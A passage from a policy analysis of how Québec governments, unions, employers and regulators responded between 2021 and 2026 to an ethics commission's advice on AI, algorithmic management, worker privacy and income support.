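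Workers outside warehouses can have the same problem. *La transformation du travail par le numérique* (2025), a brief from the Québec union federation CSQ, describes a platform driver whom a passenger rates out of five stars after a ride of five or ten minutes. The platform has in effect made the customer a supervisor, and the customer's bad mood can affect the driver's record.

Monitoring can also protect people. The health and safety benefits of AI that De Serres and Marchand list include systems that detect dangers in real time, check that workers wear protective equipment and track their bodily functions. The harms they found in the research were mainly psychosocial, including insecurity about losing one's job to AI. A wristband that measures heart rate could warn a foundry worker of heat exhaustion, but the same readings could show a manager which workers slow down after lunch. The effect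 on health depends heavily on who sees the data and what else they may do with it. A rule that limits data to the purpose it was collected for would protect workers better than a ban on the wristband.

Obvia (2026), a Québec-based observatory on the social effects of AI and digital technology, reports that 22% of survey respondents say they are under algorithmic management. The true share may well be higher, because about a quarter of workers do not know whether they are exposed to AI or whether their organisation uses it. Professionals and people with more education were especially likely to describe AI as beneficial, citing productivity, lighter work and autonomy. This fits the amplifying effect, although a survey of opinions cannot show that AI caused the difference.

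The 2023 report contains sixteen recommendations. CSQ places nine of them directly within the labour ministry's field because they concern work and labour law. Those nine therefore required action from a minister other than the one the Commission advises.

The Commission says its recommendations broadly aim to regulate algorithmic management and to promote a balanced dialogue about how workplaces introduce and use it. It also urged managers, staff, unions, joint sector associations and civil society groups to examine its proposals. This returned to the subject of Recommendation 11, but this time workers and employers had a specific set of tools to discuss. A balanced dialogue is a demanding aim, because workers cannot discuss a scheduling formula on equal terms if only the employer and its supplier have seen it.

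### What privacy law already required

Privacy law already addressed part of that information gap. Since 22 September 2023, less than two months before the Commission's report came out, Québec's private-sector privacy act has required firms to tell people when they use personal information to make a fully automated decision about them. Firms must do this no later than when they announce the decision.

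On request, the firm must also disclose which personal information it used and the main reasons and factors behind the decision, and it must tell the person about the right to correct that information. The firm must let the person put their case to a member of staff who can review the decision. Public bodies have similar duties.

These rights are substantial, but the word "entirely" limits them. According to the law firm Dentons, employers must notify employees only about fully automated decisions. If 200 people apply for a job and software rejects 150 of them without human involvement, the employer must tell those 150 that a machine decided. If the software instead ranks all 200 and a recruiter approves the ranking after a brief look, the employer can argue that a person made the decision and that no notice was necessary, even though the software may have had just as much influence.

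Employees have a separate right of access to their personal information. Dentons points out that this right covers predictions and other conclusions that an AI system generates about a person. An employee could therefore ask to see a score that estimates how likely she is to resign. But she would first have to suspect that the score exists, and a quarter of workers do not know whether their employer uses AI.

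The Commission d'accès à l'information (CAI), Québec's privacy regulator, has taken a similar interest in surveillance at work. In its January 2025 brief to the labour ministry, the CAI cites two 2023 resolutions, a Canadian one on employees' privacy and an international one on AI and employment. It is particularly wary of facial recognition and fingerprint systems, software that analyses employees' activity in real time, and location tracking that can follow a person constantly.

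The CAI recognised that individual rights do not cover everything. Canadian HR Reporter's *New guidance from Quebec signals future direction for AI* quotes the CAI's warning that algorithmic management should not by itself dictate nearly all of people's schedules, pay and working conditions. A worker can correct a wrong entry in her file, but this gives her no influence over the pace that the software sets for the whole warehouse.

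CAI suggested that employers involve employees in decisions about AI, for instance through a committee. Québec's labour advisory committee later took a similar position, and the law firm Lavery proposes involving employees in assessing the impact of algorithms. CAI also favoured identifying and banning unacceptable uses of AI at work, which would protect workers who have no committee and do not know what to ask for.

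## Reception and government action, 2021 to 2026

Éric Girard, the minister who received the 2021 opinion, had no duty to follow it, so its influence depended on whether ministries, unions and employers chose to use it. Several organisations cited the Commission in the years that followed, but a citation does not show that an organisation acted on the advice. A government may also adopt a measure that resembles the advice for other reasons.

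### What the unions had asked for

The unions' demands go back to FTQ's *Pour une transition numérique juste des milieux de travail* (2020), a brief the federation addressed to the Commission fifteen months before the opinion appeared. Like the Commission, FTQ doubted that AI would soon destroy jobs on a massive scale, citing labour shortages and Québec firms' slow adoption of the technology. It also noted that atypical work had fallen from 38.3% of employment in 2010 to 35.6% in 2019. This decline does not fit well with the Commission's fear that AI would increase such work, although platform work could have grown while the total fell.

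The FTQ and the Commission both wanted better income support and more attention to basic skills. They differed mainly over what employers should be required to do.

| Subject | FTQ, 2020 | The Commission, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Platform workers | Apply existing labour law, with platforms as employers | Protect all atypical workers, preferably through rules for each sector |
| Public money for new technology | Attach conditions on training and redeployment | Study its effects on inequality |
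| Training | Employers pay for it and set aside working time | Government programmes, wider access and career guidance |
| Technological change | Negotiate it with workers | Encourage participation and assess whether to create rights |

If a warehouse received a tax break for buying robots, FTQ's proposal would require the firm to retrain or redeploy workers whose jobs the robots threatened. The Commission's proposal would have officials study whether such tax breaks made work less secure, which could improve the next programme but would come too late to help these workers.

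SCFP, an FTQ affiliate that supported the federation's brief, added examples from its members' workplaces. It reported that automated control rooms had allowed television employers to cut two-thirds of the staff needed to produce news bulletins. It also described how AI could lower pay without eliminating a job. In many unionised workplaces, each responsibility earns points that determine the salary. If software starts assigning a team's tasks, the team leader loses that responsibility and may lose the pay attached to it.

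SCFP's most practical proposal concerned the "1% law", which ties employers' required spending on training to their payroll. A hypothetical firm with a payroll of $10 million has to spend $100,000. If automation reduces the payroll to $7 million, the obligation falls to $70,000, just when the remaining staff have more to learn. SCFP suggested adding a percentage of the firm's investment in disruptive technology to the formula. If the firm had invested $3 million in its new system, adding 1% of that would restore the missing $30,000. The Commission did not mention this law in any of its recommendations.

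### Eleven recommendations in a ministry paper

Eric Boulé and three colleagues at Québec's employment ministry wrote a reflection paper on AI in April 2023 and updated it in March 2024. Ahua (2026), the ministry's access-to-information officer, released it in response to a request for documents on jobs that AI might eliminate in the province. The ministry is responsible for income support and employment services, so several of the Commission's recommendations concerned its programmes.

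Boulé and his colleagues reproduced all eleven recommendations and explained that together they covered the emerging concerns about AI and work from the standpoint of distributive justice. They did not say which recommendations the ministry accepted. The paper ends with fourteen questions for discussion, including whether AI could solve the labour shortage and whether work might disappear. None of them concerns whether to increase income support or whom to train first. Maclure had written in his letter to Girard that the Commission was leaving aside exaggerated and highly speculative views of automation, but some of the ministry's questions invite discussion of such views.

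The paper also pairs the Commission's newer recommendations with its older findings. Boulé and his colleagues summarised the 2019 reflection paper, including its warning that AI might eliminate more jobs than it created. They did not summarise the evidence in the 2021 opinion, which had led the Commission to expect AI to change the content of jobs more than their number. An official who read only the ministry's paper could easily mistake the recommendations for a response to mass unemployment.

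The ministry's paper leaves out the Commission's reminder about essential and digital skills, although it has a section on digital literacy. That section relies on UNESCO and a Canadian skills centre. The ministry and the Commission thus held similar views on the subject, but nothing in the paper indicates that one got them from the other.

The paper is also relevant to Recommendation 1, which called for data on AI's effects in Québec. The request for documents had covered figures on job losses in the province. The paper instead summarises estimates by other organisations, such as the International Monetary Fund's finding that AI could affect about 40% of jobs worldwide. That figure also measures exposure to AI, not jobs lost in Québec.

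Ahua withheld two other documents, one for the minister and one related to a decision still in progress. By law, the ministry may keep the second type confidential until it decides, or for five years if it makes no decision. The ministry was therefore still weighing at least one decision connected with AI and employment in April 2026.

### The innovation council's wider programme

In April 2023 the government also asked the province's innovation council, the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec, to lead a public reflection on how to regulate AI. The council brought together nearly 250 experts, received more than 420 written contributions and held a forum for about 1,500 people. A thematic file from the council (2024) lists Guillaume Pelletier, an ethics adviser at the Commission.

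*Prêt pour l'IA* (Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy, 2024) sets out the council's 12 priority recommendations and 25 complementary ones. The council wanted a dedicated AI law, with rules that depended on the severity of the risk, and an authority independent of the executive to enforce it. It also called for a rapid review of labour law and social policy.

That review resembles the Commission's request to modernise labour standards, but it is broader and vaguer. The Commission had specified that atypical workers needed protection and collective representation, while the council asked the government to start a process that might or might not help platform workers. Six of the council's twelve priorities dealt with research, support for AI businesses, computing power, data and the state's own AI projects.

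The two bodies also differed on training. The council wanted schools and universities to teach AI literacy, and it proposed training instructors who could bring workers and organisations up to date. This could reach many people quickly, but it would do less for the low-paid workers the Commission wanted to put first unless someone reserved places and working time for them.

The council endorsed the Commission most clearly when, according to CSQ, it asked the government to carry out all the recommendations in the 2023 report on algorithmic management. The twelve priorities do not mention the Commission, so this request is presumably among the complementary recommendations. The employment ministry gave weaker support, because it only listed the proposals.

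### The consultation on digital workplaces

The labour ministry consulted interested groups on digital technology at work from 6 December 2024 to 26 January 2025. In its first recommendation, CSQ asked the ministry to carry out the Commission's 2023 report in full. It praised the Commission's reasoning, especially because labour was outside the Commission's field. For the same reason, it thought the proposals needed more work to fit Québec's labour relations system.

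CSQ then proposed that the law define the right to disconnect from work and require every employer to adopt a policy on it. It also wanted health and safety committees to draft those policies. An employee whose manager messages her at ten in the evening could then point to a rule instead of relying on the manager's goodwill.

Both union federations also worried about strikes. Since 1978 Québec has restricted the use of replacement workers during a strike or lockout, but part of the ban applies only to work done in the employer's establishment. One newspaper publisher kept printing during a lockout by using freelancers who worked elsewhere. FTQ had warned in 2020 that software able to write or translate could make this easier. Such software could weaken workers' bargaining power even in a firm that never used it to monitor or rate them.

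CSQ also recalled a 2003 expert report on protecting people in non-traditional work, which had led to no action after a change of government. FTQ had asked the Commission to revive the same report. By the time the Commission made Recommendation 8, governments had had a detailed proposal on atypical workers for eighteen years.

*Consultation sur la transformation des milieux de travail par le numérique* (Lévesque, Garneau and colleagues, 2025) presented the ministry with the views of researchers at Obvia, the observatory on AI's social effects. One of its seven authors was Tania Saba, a professor of industrial relations who had reviewed a draft of the 2021 opinion. She later spoke for Obvia before the labour advisory committee. Because people can share ideas without citing them, the Commission's influence is hard to trace in either direction.

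CCTM (2026), the committee through which unions and employers advise the labour minister, reported that some groups in the consultation had asked for new legislation and others had opposed it. More than fourteen months after the consultation closed, the ministry was still analysing the responses.

### What unions and employers agreed in 2026

On 20 October 2025, the labour minister, Jean Boulet, asked the members of the CCTM for a common view on AI at work, including possible changes to laws and regulations. Four union and four employer representatives held fourteen meetings and consulted eight organisations and experts to prepare it. The full committee agreed on eighteen recommendations on 9 April 2026.

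The Commission was not one of the eight. The CCTM did not mention it in the main text, even in the passage on algorithmic management, the subject of the Commission's 2023 report. The CCTM's members worked instead from six proposals by the privacy regulator, the Commission d'accès à l'information, and agreed to weaker versions of several.

| Subject | Privacy regulator's proposal | CCTM's recommendation |
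|---|---|---|
| AI and surveillance tools in use | Require employers to disclose them in their privacy policies | Add the subject to the regulator's guide on writing such policies |
| Plans to automate decisions, partly or fully | Require employers to tell staff once the plan is firm | Have the regulator encourage employers to tell staff |
| Effects on fundamental rights | Make an assessment compulsory | Promote an assessment process |
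| Staff involvement in the assessment | Provide for it | Provide for it, in a form that each workplace agrees on |
| Emotion recognition, most biometric categorisation and fully automated decisions with major effects | Ban them | Note that existing privacy laws cover biometric categorisation |

In the first three rows, the CCTM kept most of the content but dropped the obligation. It dropped more in the last row, on emotion recognition, which a call centre might use to judge from an agent's voice whether she is bored. The European Union prohibits emotion recognition at work, as the CCTM pointed out, but the CCTM's members did not recommend a similar ban for Québec.

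The members went beyond current privacy law by recommending that employers give staff advance notice of partly automated decisions as well as fully automated ones. If an employer followed this advice, a supervisor who approved a schedule drawn up by software would have to explain the software's role.

They also supported collective requests for data. Drivers who compare their ratings might notice that the system treats night shifts unfairly, which one driver could not tell from her own rating alone. Unions and employers would still have to agree on how to handle the requests, and workplaces without a union would need another form of consultation.

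Both sides agreed that firms should support lifelong learning and help employees move to new jobs. They wanted managers, senior executives, employees and their representatives to learn about AI and its effects on work. The members also stressed literacy and numeracy, as the Commission had. But they set no budget, promised no working time for training and gave no priority to the workers most at risk, so a firm could follow their advice and still spend most of its training money on analysts and executives.

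The FTQ had wanted employers to pay for training and make time for it. It had also wanted workers to negotiate technological change, including whether a project was worth pursuing. In 2026 its representative on the subcommittee helped draft a text that encourages dialogue from the design stage onwards but adds no rule requiring employers to take part.

The CCTM did not say which side had resisted which proposal. Boulet had asked for recommendations that both sides could support, which tends to keep disagreements out of the final text, but the split over legislation is still fairly easy to see. FTQ and CSQ, both on the subcommittee, had called for changes to labour law, yet none of the eighteen recommendations proposes an amendment. The members wrote instead that they needed further work to document whether the law should change. The employers' groups probably preferred this outcome, although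 the CCTM never named the opponents of legislation in the earlier consultation.

The joint text contains some of the reasonable case for caution. Small firms have little money or expertise to spare, and they already have to comply with new health and safety rules. The owner of a shop with twelve employees would have to assess a scheduling program herself, probably from documents that the supplier wrote. These difficulties are a good reason for simpler duties and public help for small firms, which the CCTM also wanted, but they do little to justify exempting a bank with a legal department.

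The CCTM proposed that the labour ministry publish a guide, that neutral research bodies monitor practice and legislation, and that the subcommittee review progress every year. Like Recommendation 11 of the 2021 opinion, these proposals would not require the government to give workers any new right to participate. If the subcommittee keeps to this schedule, its first review will come around April 2027 and could show how many employers tell their staff about AI when no law requires it.

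### What became of the 2021 requests

The CCTM's text, an agreement between unions and employers, deals mainly with the questions about organising work that the Commission had postponed in 2021. It barely touches the questions of distribution that the Commission had put first. None of its eighteen recommendations covers income support, the work premium, employment insurance or the status of platform workers, partly because the minister chosen, Boulet, does not set taxes and the federal government runs employment insurance.

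The CCTM's first recommendation confirms that existing labour law applies when an employer uses AI. This helps an employee whose manager blames a decision on the software, but not a driver whose platform denies employing her, because she must first show that the law covers her. In January 2025, CSQ was still asking how to protect such workers when their real employer is hard to identify. Neither the employment ministry's paper nor the CCTM's text attributes any change in the law on this point to the Commission.

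Health and safety law comes closer to providing the participation the Commission wanted. A regulation in force since October 2025 sets out how workplaces must organise prevention. According to the CCTM, establishments with more than 20 employees need a health and safety committee and a prevention programme, while smaller ones need a liaison officer and an action plan. All employers must identify psychosocial risks, such as a heavy workload or a lack of autonomy. The CCTM recommended using these bodies to examine AI systems before they cause harm.

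A warehouse committee could therefore discuss whether a new picking system sets an exhausting pace, even if the warehouse has no union. It would have much less to say about who should receive the money the system saves. The arrangement came from a 2021 reform of workplace health and safety, so its resemblance to the Commission's advice is no evidence that the Commission inspired it.

The maximum work premium for a single person rose by $293 between 2020 and 2026. This resembles the increase in Recommendation 4, but about $68 of it comes from the faster build-up of the premium, which the government had announced well before the opinion. The other $225 comes from an 18% rise in the income at which the premium peaks, during several years of high inflation.
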